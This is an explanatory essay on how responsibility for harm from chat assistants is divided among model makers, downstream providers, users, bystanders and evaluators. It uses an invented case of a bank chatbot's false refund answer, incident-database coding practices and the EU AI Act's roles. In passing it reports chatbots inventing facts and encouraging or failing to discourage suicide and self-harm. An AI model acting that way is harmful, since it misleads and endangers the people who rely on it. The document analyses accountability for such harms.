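# Assigning developer, deployer and user roles when general-purpose AI models cause harm

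## The parties behind a chat assistant and the senses of responsibility

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Most people use such a model through a chat assistant, where they type requests and read the model's answers. When an answer harms someone, several parties may have contributed: the company that trained the model, the company that offers the assistant, the person who typed the request and the people who tested the model. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and public databases of AI incidents, sort these parties into roles such as developer, provider, deployer and user. A party's role determines what duties it has, whether it pays compensation and whether its name appears in the incident record.

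### One answer, from training to reader

In an invented case, Ines finds a flat online and asks a chat assistant whether she could get her deposit back if the landlord turned out to be a fraud. The assistant wrongly answers that her bank will reverse any transfer within thirty days on request. Ines sends 4,000 euros to the supposed landlord, who disappears. Half of the money belonged to her sister Marta, who has never used the assistant. Ines is the end user, and Marta is a bystander, meaning a person harmed by an assistant's output or use without having used it.

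The false answer came from a tendency to invent refund rules, which the model acquired during training. Its maker trained it on a great deal of text and then on examples of the behaviour the maker wanted. Makers steer this process but do not fully control it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in a new situation.

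A chat assistant combines the trained model with system instructions, a text that users usually don't see and that sets out what the assistant is for and how it should behave. Separate programs called filters block some requests and some answers. OpenAI lists memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies as further layers, and notes that its published rules describe "the model, not the entire product".

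Evaluators run tests at various stages and may work for the maker, an outside organisation, or the company that builds the finished product. Suppose one of them noticed before release that the model invents refund rules, and told the maker. She could report the fault but not fix it or hold back the release. Her test also covered only the bare model, and the instructions and filters that a company adds later can remove a fault or create a new one.

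Ines could have received the same answer through the maker's own app, through her bank's customer chatbot, which runs on the maker's model, or through a free website where a hobbyist runs a copy he has downloaded and altered. Control over the layers differs in each case.

| Layer | Maker's own app | Bank's chatbot | Hobbyist's altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Maker | Maker | Maker, then the hobbyist |
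| System instructions | Maker | Bank, within the maker's limits | Hobbyist |
| Filters | Maker | Maker and bank | Hobbyist, who may run none |
| Conversation records | Maker | Bank, and often the maker | Hobbyist, if he keeps any |
| Correction or withdrawal | Maker | Bank for the chatbot, maker for the model | Hobbyist for his own copy |

In the app, the maker controls everything except Ines's question and her decision to pay. With the bank's chatbot, the maker and the bank divide control. The bank is a downstream provider, a company that builds its own AI system on a model, often one from another supplier. Its software sends Ines's question to the maker's computers through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's, and shows her the reply.

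OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, described such a division in detail. It ranked instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: OpenAI's fixed rules, OpenAI's system messages, the business customer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context alone could override. A business customer might not know that OpenAI had inserted a system message, let alone what it contained, and the user might be unaware of both OpenAI's instructions and the customer's. The model had no way to determine whether there was an end user separate from the business customer. OpenAI also committed to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, but only encouraged business customers to do the same. Ines would therefore have a firmer promise of such access when using the model through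 OpenAI's app than through the bank.

The hobbyist, by contrast, has downloaded the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. He has retrained them so that the answers sound more confident, and he has removed the warnings about money. The maker cannot see his website, correct his copy or switch it off, and Ines may never learn his name.

### Four senses of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for Ines's loss may be asking about four different things.

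One sense of responsibility is causation. On the bank's route, the maker's training gave the model a tendency to invent refund rules, the bank left its real transfer rules out of the system instructions, Ines made the payment, and the fraudster took the money. All four are causes of the loss, but the fraudster is the most to blame and is also the party Ines is least likely to find.

A duty is something a party must do before or after harm, whether or not anyone receives compensation. If the law requires the bank to check what its chatbot tells customers about payments, the bank breaches its duty by skipping the check, even if nobody loses money.

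Liability, the legal obligation to compensate the person harmed, can fall on a party that broke no duty. Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault. An insurer that had no involvement with the chatbot may also pay the compensation.

Responsibility can also mean being publicly named. A newspaper may put the maker in its headline because readers know the brand, while the bank settles with Ines in private. The headline does some damage to the maker's reputation but doesn't establish whether the maker is responsible in any of the other three senses.

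So in a single case, the maker may have helped cause the harm, the bank breached a duty, the bank's insurer paid, and the press named only the maker. The evaluator caused none of the harm, but she may have a duty to pass on what she found.

### Many hands

Scholars of organisations call the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to pin responsibility on any one of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computer systems raise a special form of this problem, because groups produce them, often using components that others made. She counted it among four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, re-examines those barriers for machine learning. Nissenbaum also observed that software vendors of the 1990s claimed strong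 property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products did.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem of many hands has since changed. The people involved used to work mostly for one organisation, or for a vendor that assembled components into a finished product. They now work for a string of organisations, each of which keeps control of its own part and sells access to it as a service. The bank rents the model from its maker, and the maker may rent computers from a cloud company. Data flows connect the parties, and the chain can change from one week to the next as suppliers update or withdraw their services.

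The bank needs the maker far more than the maker needs any one bank, so the maker can offer a non-negotiable standard contract, reserve the right to change the service and disclaim accountability for what customers do with it. Every product built on a biased or unreliable model also inherits those flaws. The bank may notice a flaw only when its chatbot does something odd, and even then be unable to tell where in the chain it began.

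The paper's most useful idea is the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with. The maker does not know the bank's transfer rules or what its customers ask, and the bank does not know how the maker trained and tested the model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both production and use to assess the risk reliably, which is a difficulty for laws that rely on risk assessment.

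They find a similar mismatch in European data protection law. A business customer of an AI service is probably the "controller", with the main legal responsibility, while the provider may be a "processor" that acts only on instructions. In practice, the provider often has more control than the customer. The EU's highest court has reduced this mismatch by holding that several parties can be controllers, each for the parts of the chain it influences, and that the facts outweigh the terms of the contract.

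The paper analyses how these chains work but does not measure how often the horizon hides something that matters. Three years later, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes documentation of the relationships between the organisations as relatively underdeveloped. Cobbe and colleagues also concentrate on models offered as a service. Their account fits the hobbyist's copy badly, because a maker who lets anyone download a model gives up most of the control they describe.

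Having many hands involved does not excuse everyone either. Cobbe and colleagues hold that some parties shape the outcome much more than others, and that those who supply only background services may bear no responsibility for it. The legal site Jotwell's review of their paper notes that the many-hands problem has led other scholars to argue for strict liability, or for enterprise liability, which charges a business with the harms its activities cause. Both proposals involve choosing who should pay for the harm instead of finding out who was at fault.

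### Placing the cost on whoever can avoid harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed the best-known way to make that choice in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He reasoned that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The loss should therefore fall on the party that can avoid the accident most cheaply, because that party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm.

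Suppose, using invented figures, that false answers about transfers cost one bank's customers 60,000 euros a year. The bank can prevent them by keeping its real rules in the system instructions, for 5,000 euros a year. The maker can train the tendency out of the model for 400,000 euros a year. Alternatively, 50,000 customers can each telephone to check, at two euros' worth of their time, for a total of 100,000 euros. The bank is therefore the cheapest avoider.

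If the maker supplies *n* similar banks, the banks together spend 5,000 × *n* euros on separate repairs, while the maker's single repair still costs 400,000 euros. Above 80 banks, the maker becomes the cheapest avoider, even though Ines's conversation is the same. A law that assigns responsibility in advance by role will get some of these cases wrong.

In practice nobody has such figures, and the accountability horizon keeps the parties from compiling them. Under uncertainty, Calabresi would place the cost on the party best able to induce the others to act. For the bank's chatbot, that party is arguably the maker, which writes the contracts and could require every bank to supply its rules. The hobbyist could have avoided the harm at no cost by leaving the warnings in place, but nobody can find him, so assigning him the cost will not change his conduct.

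The argument also concerns incentives more than fairness. If telephoning were easy enough, Ines would bear the loss under this argument, and perhaps she could accept that. But Marta had no opportunity to telephone anyone.

### The same words for different parties

In ordinary speech, the developer of an AI model is the company that trained it. OpenAI's 2025 edition of its Model Spec instead defined a developer as "a customer of the OpenAI API", which in the invented case is the bank. It added that OpenAI sometimes acts as the developer in its own products, and that people who build extensions for ChatGPT may do so too. It also sometimes used "user" as shorthand for "user or developer".

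OpenAI has since revised the document, publishing a new edition on 29 October 2026. The new edition still calls business customers developers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them and users direct the model's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the previous one and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant".

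According to Mowshowitz, the sources of risk in the new edition include failures originating with GPT, manipulation by third parties, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The first of these places a fault in the model but leaves open whether the company that trained the model should answer for it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would call the bank an operator. Its announcement of the constitution that sets out Claude's intended values and behaviour distinguishes Anthropic itself, "the operators who build on our API", and end users. But "operator" is used no more consistently than "developer". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for the company that integrates a model into a service, and "downstream operators" for firms that may add further processing on top. The use of "user" has also changed. Cobbe and colleagues noted that the "user" in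 the draft AI Act was generally the business customer of an AI service; the adopted Act calls a party that uses an AI system under its authority a "deployer".

"The developer is responsible" can therefore refer to the maker or to the bank, depending on whose terms the speaker is using. The plainest usage is to reserve "developer" for whoever trains or builds the model or system, and to treat each company's labels as that company's own terms.

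### Four questions for testing a role definition

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Four questions make a fair test of any role definition. Two come from these criteria, and the other two concern the person harmed and the gaps between roles.

One way to assign responsibility is to identify who could have prevented the harm. A duty is useless if the party that holds it cannot carry it out. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act on this ground, because a customer who used an AI service for an unintended purpose could have become responsible for how someone else had trained the model. But the ability to prevent harm is too broad a test on its own, since with hindsight almost everyone in the chain could have done something. Calabresi's approach narrows it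 by comparing costs and placing responsibility on the party that could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost.

Prevention also depends on information, so it matters *who knew or could have known*. The maker knew about the invented refund rules after the evaluator's report. The bank did not, though it might have found out by spending a morning asking its own chatbot about transfers. The question includes "could have known" because companies would otherwise benefit from not looking.

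Ines has the more practical concern of whom the harmed person can hold to account. A definition may identify the right party and still leave her with an anonymous hobbyist, a company on another continent or a contract that disclaims all liability. Marta's position is weaker because she has no contract with anyone in the chain, so a role definition that works only for customers would not help her or other bystanders.

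*Is any necessary duty left unassigned?* This question tests the definitions together, since each can look sensible alone even when none of them covers a necessary task. Suppose the evaluator must report to the maker, the maker must keep records of known faults, and the bank must act on the faults it knows about. All three can comply while the chatbot goes on promising refunds, because nobody was required to tell the bank about the fault.

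## How incident databases record developers, deployers and users

If a newspaper reported Ines's loss, the case could enter an incident database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The entry would not compensate Ines or create any duty for the bank, but researchers count entries to learn who causes harm and who suffers it. How a database defines its fields therefore affects whom readers of those studies blame.

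### The fields of the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors distinguish reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, with every report about that event attached. If Ines later sued the bank, her court filing would become another report on the same incident.

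*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules, which date from 1 October 2026. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The database uses four fields to record the parties and the technology.

| Field | Definition | Typical entries |
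|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Whoever "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology | Model makers, vendors, research groups |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system | Employers, agencies, platforms, law firms, schools, users, attackers |
| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties | Whoever suffered the harm or narrowly escaped it | People, groups, institutions |
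| Implicated systems | The technology and workflows involved | Named products, and classes such as "chatbots" |

The labels include the word "alleged" because editors record what sources claim and do not rule on it.

Editors use a but-for test to decide whether an AI system is implicated. They ask whether the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The system need not be the main cause. Cloning software is implicated in a scam that uses a cloned voice, even if it worked as its maker intended, but no AI system is implicated when employee data leaks through ordinary access controls, even if the company collected the data for an AI programme.

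Before recording a chatbot's false answer as an incident, editors look for a consequence, such as a person relying on the answer, a disclosure of private information or a psychological injury. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors could record one if a bank clerk had stopped Ines's transfer, but normally not if the chatbot's own filter had blocked the false answer. The database therefore holds little evidence of the harms that developers' and deployers' safeguards prevent.

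The database has no field for evaluators. Editors also normally exclude benchmark failures and model errors confined to testing, although they can make an exception when a test leads to a concrete harm. The incident records would therefore not mention the evaluator who noticed the invented refund rules before release. Editors could at most record her finding as an "issue", the database's term for a hazard that has not yet led to a known harm.

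### Employers, users and attackers in one field

The deployer field covers parties with very different amounts of control, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website, a lawyer who files a brief containing invented cases, and a fraudster who clones a voice. Atherton and McGregor also classify people who create deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video imitating real people) as deployers rather than developers. The EU AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly, excluding personal, non-professional use.

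Editors can recover some of the lost detail by recording both a name and a class, such as a named firm and "law firms". They treat a social media platform as an implicated system if it merely carried the harmful content, and as a deployer only if it ran the AI. One company can appear as both developer and deployer.

The earlier guide defined developers as those "responsible for producing either the parts or the whole intelligent system" and deployers as those "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed in the real world" (quoted in Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). Editors therefore had to decide who was responsible before filling in the field. The new definitions list acts instead, which a news report is more likely to establish than responsibility.

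The new list also makes ordinary users deployers. Ines used her bank's chatbot intentionally, which is enough under the new wording, although it would be odd to call her "responsible for" it. The change is probably smaller for attackers, since Richards and colleagues found "unknown-hacker" in the deployer field of older entries. The 2026 rules apply to new and actively revised entries, and editors are to clean up old ones only through planned projects, so anyone who counts deployers across the whole database will mix entries from both periods.

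A list of acts is easier to apply but less useful for identifying who could have prevented the harm. Both the bank and Ines fit the definition of a deployer, although the bank could have prevented the false answer and Ines could only have checked it.

### Coding Ines's case

Suppose a local newspaper reports Ines's loss and the false promise her bank's chatbot made. She tells the reporter she had doubts and would not have paid without that promise. The bank says it built the chatbot on "a leading AI model" but does not name the model's maker. The article also mentions Marta's share of the money.

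An editor first checks that there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a real harm and an adequate source. The article supplies all four, even though the model is unnamed.

The but-for test is harder to apply. One careful editor might accept Ines's statement that the answer persuaded her to pay. Another might note that she made the statement after losing the money, and that people often pay fake landlords without consulting a chatbot. The second editor might leave the case out, or include it with "reportedly" in the title. Even if both editors include the case, they could fill in the fields differently.

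| Field | One editor | Another editor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | "Large language model developers" | The same class, and the bank |
| Deployer | The bank | The bank and "chatbot users" |
| Harmed party | "Chatbot users" | "Chatbot users" and "scam victims", to include Marta |
| Implicated systems | The bank's chatbot; "chatbots" | The bank's chatbot; "chatbots"; "large language models" |

Neither editor names the model's maker, because the guide forbids them to infer a developer from a system's style or from which models are most common. They disagree about whether the bank is also a developer. The bank wrote the instructions and assembled the product, and Atherton and McGregor count interfaces and workflows as parts of an AI system. But the bank did not train the model that invented the rule. The choice affects later statistics, because a researcher could count the second editor's entry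 as a case where the developer and deployer were the same organisation.

The editors disagree over the deployer because of the words "intentionally used". The second editor applies them literally and lists the victim's own group among the deployers. The first editor thinks it is misleading to put Ines in the same field as the bank.

Both entries omit the fraudster from the role fields. He took the money but used no AI, so he is neither a developer nor a deployer and can appear only in the written description. If the evaluator's warning to the maker became public a year later, editors could attach the news as a further report, but no field would record that the maker had been warned.

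People can disagree in this way without being careless. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the database hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of those schemes to the full database.

### Recording causes: the OECD and MIT

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a common format for incident reports so that countries can compare them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the link between the AI system and the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type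 of harm.

The form has a single optional text box for naming the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system. Someone reporting Ines's case could therefore complete the form without naming the bank or the maker, or name both without specifying which developed the system and which deployed it.

The framework records causes in more detail. Submitters choose from a list one or more ways in which an AI system can be linked to an incident. In Ines's case, they could select the model's false answer as a direct cause and add human error by the operator, since the bank had configured the chatbot badly. The accompanying explanation distinguishes errors by developers, operators and users, but the form has a single "human error" option with a space for details, so it records who made the error only if the submitter writes it there.

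Ines's own part would probably count as overreliance. The OECD puts overreliance in the same category as intentional misuse, so her trust in her bank's chatbot would be grouped with a criminal's use of a cloned voice.

The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which in March 2025 collected incidents automatically from news outlets. Perset and colleagues' summary of its contents at the time listed the type of harm, the groups affected and the industry, but not the developer or deployer. They planned to open the monitor to public submissions in the new format.

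MIT researchers classify the causes of AI risks without assigning them to named parties. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes their causal taxonomy as having three parts: the entity that caused the risk (human, AI or other), whether it acted intentionally, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. "Human" could mean an engineer at the maker, an employee of the bank, Ines or the fraudster, and "AI" doesn't identify anyone who trained, configured or sold the system.

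MIT applies the taxonomy in its AI Incident Tracker, where a language model classifies reports from the AI Incident Database. The model classified about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as arising before deployment. The 2% figure is weak evidence that early decisions rarely matter, because the database normally excludes failures that stay in testing. Ines's loss occurred after deployment, although training partly caused it. MIT reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

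### Who is named and who responds

Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025 and 4,743 attached reports. In almost 45% of incidents, the developer and the deployer were the same organisation. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of incidents (about 90), and 80% of those involved deepfakes. Large technology companies appeared as developer or deployer in 35% of all incidents, and in 68% of those where one organisation held both roles.

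These figures cover every kind of AI, including 41 incidents related to Tesla crashes, so they do not measure how often chat assistants cause harm. They also depend on how the researchers treated missing names. Richards and colleagues found both parties identified in 71.5% of incidents, so the developer was unknown in at most 28.5%. MIT's undated page *Alleged Developers* lists the developer as unknown in almost half. A later influx of anonymous deepfakes or a different treatment of labels such as "chatbot developers" could explain the gap, but the page does not provide enough information to confirm either.

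Richards and colleagues also examined the reports that editors had been tagging as "responses" since 2023. The tag originally meant an official public statement by the system's alleged developer or deployer. Of the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, only five met that definition. The others mostly described action by victims, schools or legislators, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator.

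Those replies often shifted the blame to another party, such as a supplier or customer. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer replied that customers could adjust the model themselves.

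Knowing who developed and deployed a system did not guarantee a response. Incidents with a single developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Incidents where neither party was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with tagged responses. Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilise because there is nobody to hold to account. However, the 33% and 29% figures rest on only about 16 and 14 incidents, and the responses to anonymous deepfakes came from people other than the developers or deployers. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that deepfakes provoke public action than that named companies fail to respond.

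Their findings on chatbots are more relevant to the bank's case. Microsoft published a blog post after its own chatbot Tay posted racist messages, and Google issued a statement about historically inaccurate images from its Gemini assistant. When other businesses had deployed a large developer's language model, the researchers found no response from the developer. They suggest that deployment by third parties may have made developers less accountable. Journalists may also have simply put their questions to the company whose name was on the product. In either case, Ines would be less likely to hear from the developer about her bank's chatbot than about the developer's own app.

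The victim's status may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month when an incident harmed an organisation, but offered only a blog post when Tay harmed users. This compares only two cases, and Richards and colleagues call their evidence on this point tentative.

The 2026 guide has since widened "response" to cover concrete action by any institution, including a court, an insurer or the harmed party. This matches what editors were already doing. It also means a tagged response no longer implies that anyone responsible for the system has answered.

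### How the nearest cause shifts blame towards users

Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC. Two coders recorded who suffered each harm and which failures contributed to it. They could assign several failures to one incident.

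| Stage of the failure | Count | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, or false claims presented as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

Use-related failures outnumber development and evaluation failures by 301 to 118, but this comparison may overstate users' share of the blame because it leaves out companies' design and release decisions. The three stages before use account for 239 failures, or 44% of the total across all stages, although one incident can count at more than one stage.

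Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes or magazine editors swamped with AI-written submissions. Li and colleagues conclude that users benefit from generative AI at little risk to themselves, while others bear the harm. They contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that most harm fell on the person using the system. They attribute the difference to the different ways generative AI causes harm.

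Readers cannot use the study to divide responsibility between a model's developer and a bank that uses it. Its failure codes refer to stages rather than parties, and its list of affected groups puts developers and deployers in one category, which includes both companies that train models and companies that customise them for a product.

The coding rule also tends to attribute harm to the last person in the chain. Li and colleagues recorded the technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm". Suppose a company releases an image model that anyone can download, a second company turns it into an app for undressing people in photographs, and a student uses the app on a classmate. The student's malice is the nearest cause, so the rule would select it. If a thousand students do the same, the database could gain a thousand cases of malicious use, all of which depend on one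 release decision and one app.

A similar pattern appears in the data. Wherever Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, its makers had built it on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. Yet only nine of the counts are for release-related failures. The student is still to blame for what he did, but the count doesn't show that restricting the app might have prevented all thousand cases, probably with less effort than policing each student.

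Nearest-cause coding can point to the developer instead of the user. Ines had no bad intention, so a coder would probably select hallucination, which falls under development. The bank would then go unrecorded, because no code clearly fits its failure to supply the transfer rules. Allowing several codes helps in some cases. When lawyers filed invented citations in court, Li and colleagues recorded both the model's hallucination and the lawyers' failure to check it.

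*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor, and allowed only one cause per incident. In one of its worked examples, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The researchers coded the case as malicious use and mentioned the unrestricted tool as a contributing failure, but did not count that failure. Yet the remedies they drew from the case, checking that the person depicted has consented and restricting what the tool can generate, fall on whoever runs the tool.

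Richards and colleagues had cited the same event as an example of an incident with no known developer or deployer, whereas a reader of the other study would blame the students.

Jiao and colleagues argue that rules centred on the end user can misplace responsibility and give companies too little reason to install controls earlier in the chain. A harmed child is often not the account holder; the girls in Almendralejo, for example, had never used the app. The argument is plausible, but the study did not test it because the researchers did not record who provided or deployed each system. They acknowledge this and base their proposed division of duties on other literature.

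Jiao and colleagues' counts show how much the results depend on the available categories. Their study of children assigned 779 incidents to human, organisational and contextual failures in deployment, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's technical behaviour and 59 to privacy and data handling. Misuse therefore made up 22%, while use-related failures made up 56% of the counts in Li and colleagues' study. Part of the difference arises because the study of children was not limited to generative AI. But Jiao and colleagues also had categories for products that were unsuitable for their setting or encouraged overreliance, so fewer cases were attributed to the user. The coders agreed only moderately on the causes (0.67 on a scale where 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions) and had particular trouble separating improper from malicious use.

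### Reading legal duties into news reports

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure whether organisations had carried out their duties. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, they removed malicious misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other cases that did not suit their question. They then used an automated search to check the remaining 480 incidents for words suggesting monitoring, reporting, correction or withdrawal. In 77.1% of these incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring required by Article 72 of the EU AI Act.

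That percentage does not measure how often companies broke the law. A journalist who reports on a harmful chatbot has little reason to describe the company's monitoring system, so an article that doesn't mention one is poor evidence that none existed. The incidents date from 2020 onwards, but the EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024. Article 72 also applies only to high-risk systems, while the researchers' figures for it cover all 480 incidents. MIT's classifier rated 26% of incidents in the wider database as high risk under the Act.

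Organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, and journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders found the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others. They warn that well-run organisations may be more likely both to monitor their systems and to comply. The method of detection was also one of the two indicators they used to judge compliance, so internal detection would have been associated with a better rating even if it had improved nothing else.

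The study also doesn't clearly separate providers from deployers. Article 72 places the duty to monitor on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. But Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot rely on deployers to monitor and report their own harms. If one company built the system and another used it, they could be criticising the wrong company.

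### What media-based counts cannot show

The number of recorded incidents can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems and how often that use causes harm. For example, if use doubled, journalists became twice as likely to report a harm, and the rate of harm per conversation halved, the number of recorded incidents would still double (2 × 2 × ½ = 2).

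One entry can also represent one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries each described many conversations, so the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the twelve were reports of safety tests, which the database usually excludes.

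News coverage determines which cases enter the databases. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports to be overrepresented. A slow harm, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, may never produce an event that a newspaper could report. Faults that companies find during development are also likely to be missing, as Li and colleagues point out, because companies often have neither a duty nor an incentive to publish them. Editors' interests also affect which cases are recorded. Richards and colleagues suspected that a small team of submitters had increased the number of incidents involving police technology.

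Company totals are a poor guide to fault. A company may appear often because it has many products, its name attracts reporters, or editors tag it generously. Ines's bank could appear more often than a careless competitor because its customers talk to the press. If an entry records no response, the company may have ignored the victim or paid her to stay silent.

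## The EU AI Act applied to a chat assistant

The European Union's AI Act assigns roles before any harm occurs and attaches duties and fines to them, whereas editors of incident databases assign roles afterward. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used to select job applicants or judge creditworthiness.

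### The roles in Article 3

The Act treats a model separately from the system built on it, so one chat assistant can have two providers. The definitions below condense the amended text of *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | A model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can form part of many different systems |
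| General-purpose AI system | A system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes, both directly and as part of other AI systems |
| Provider | Whoever develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, for payment or free |
| Downstream provider | The provider of a system that integrates an AI model, whether its own or another company's |
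| Deployer | Whoever uses an AI system under its authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity" |

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb based on the amount of computing used in training. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computing its training took.

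Applied to the three routes by which Ines could have received her false answer, the definitions give these roles:

| Role | Maker's own app | Bank's chatbot | Hobbyist's altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Maker | Maker | Original maker; the hobbyist only if he changes the model enough |
| Provider of the system | Maker | Bank | Hobbyist, if he acts commercially |
| Deployer | Possibly the maker | Bank | Probably nobody |

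The bank has never trained a model, but it is a provider because it built the chatbot and offers it under its own name. If it had licensed a finished chatbot from a software vendor, the vendor would probably be the provider and the bank only a deployer.

The maker of the app has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market when its maker builds it into a publicly available chatbot, and the app is itself a general-purpose AI system. Under the definition in the table, the maker is also its own downstream provider.

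The bank could also take on the model provider's duties. This could happen if a foreign maker supplies its model only outside the EU and clearly rules out its use inside, but the bank obtains the model abroad and builds its chatbot on it anyway. The Commission would then treat the bank as the model's provider, and the bank would have to document training that it never saw.

*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps the Act's six categories of operator, which also include importers and distributors. None of them covers an evaluator, a private end user or a bystander such as Marta.

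### Private use and the missing deployer

Ines is not a deployer when she asks the app about her deposit, because she is arranging her own housing. If a letting agent typed the same question on a client's behalf, the agency would be a deployer. Article 2(10) also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties, so Ines would have none of those duties even if a court called her a deployer.

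The app therefore has a provider, but whether it has a deployer depends on what "using" means. The maker runs the computers, writes the system instructions and can withdraw the app at any time, which looks like using a system under its own authority. The Act also allows one company to hold both roles. In its summary of the Commission's 2026 transparency guidelines, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an organisation that develops a generative system in-house and uses it to make deepfakes.

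In that example, however, the organisation uses the system for its own purposes, whereas the maker of a chat app supplies it for other people's. The Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use "directly to the deployer or for own use", which suggests that a deployer is either a customer who receives the system or a provider who uses it itself. If hosting alone counted as use, the provider of nearly every online AI service would also be a deployer, and the distinction between the roles would lose much of its point. The narrower reading, in which hosting alone is not use, fits the text better, and it leaves the app without a deployer. The bank is more clearly a deployer, since its chatbot does work that its call centre would otherwise do.

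The choice of reading makes almost no difference to Ines. Most deployer duties concern high-risk systems, and an assistant that answers questions about bank transfers is not normally high-risk. Even if the maker counted as a deployer, the Act would not require it to check those answers.

Having no deployer matters more for deepfakes, because deployers must disclose that they are artificial. Someone who makes a convincing fake video of a neighbour for private amusement is not a deployer. If the company running the tool is not a deployer either, nobody has to add a visible label. The provider must still embed a machine-readable mark, but the neighbour's friends might watch the video without ever running the software that detects it.

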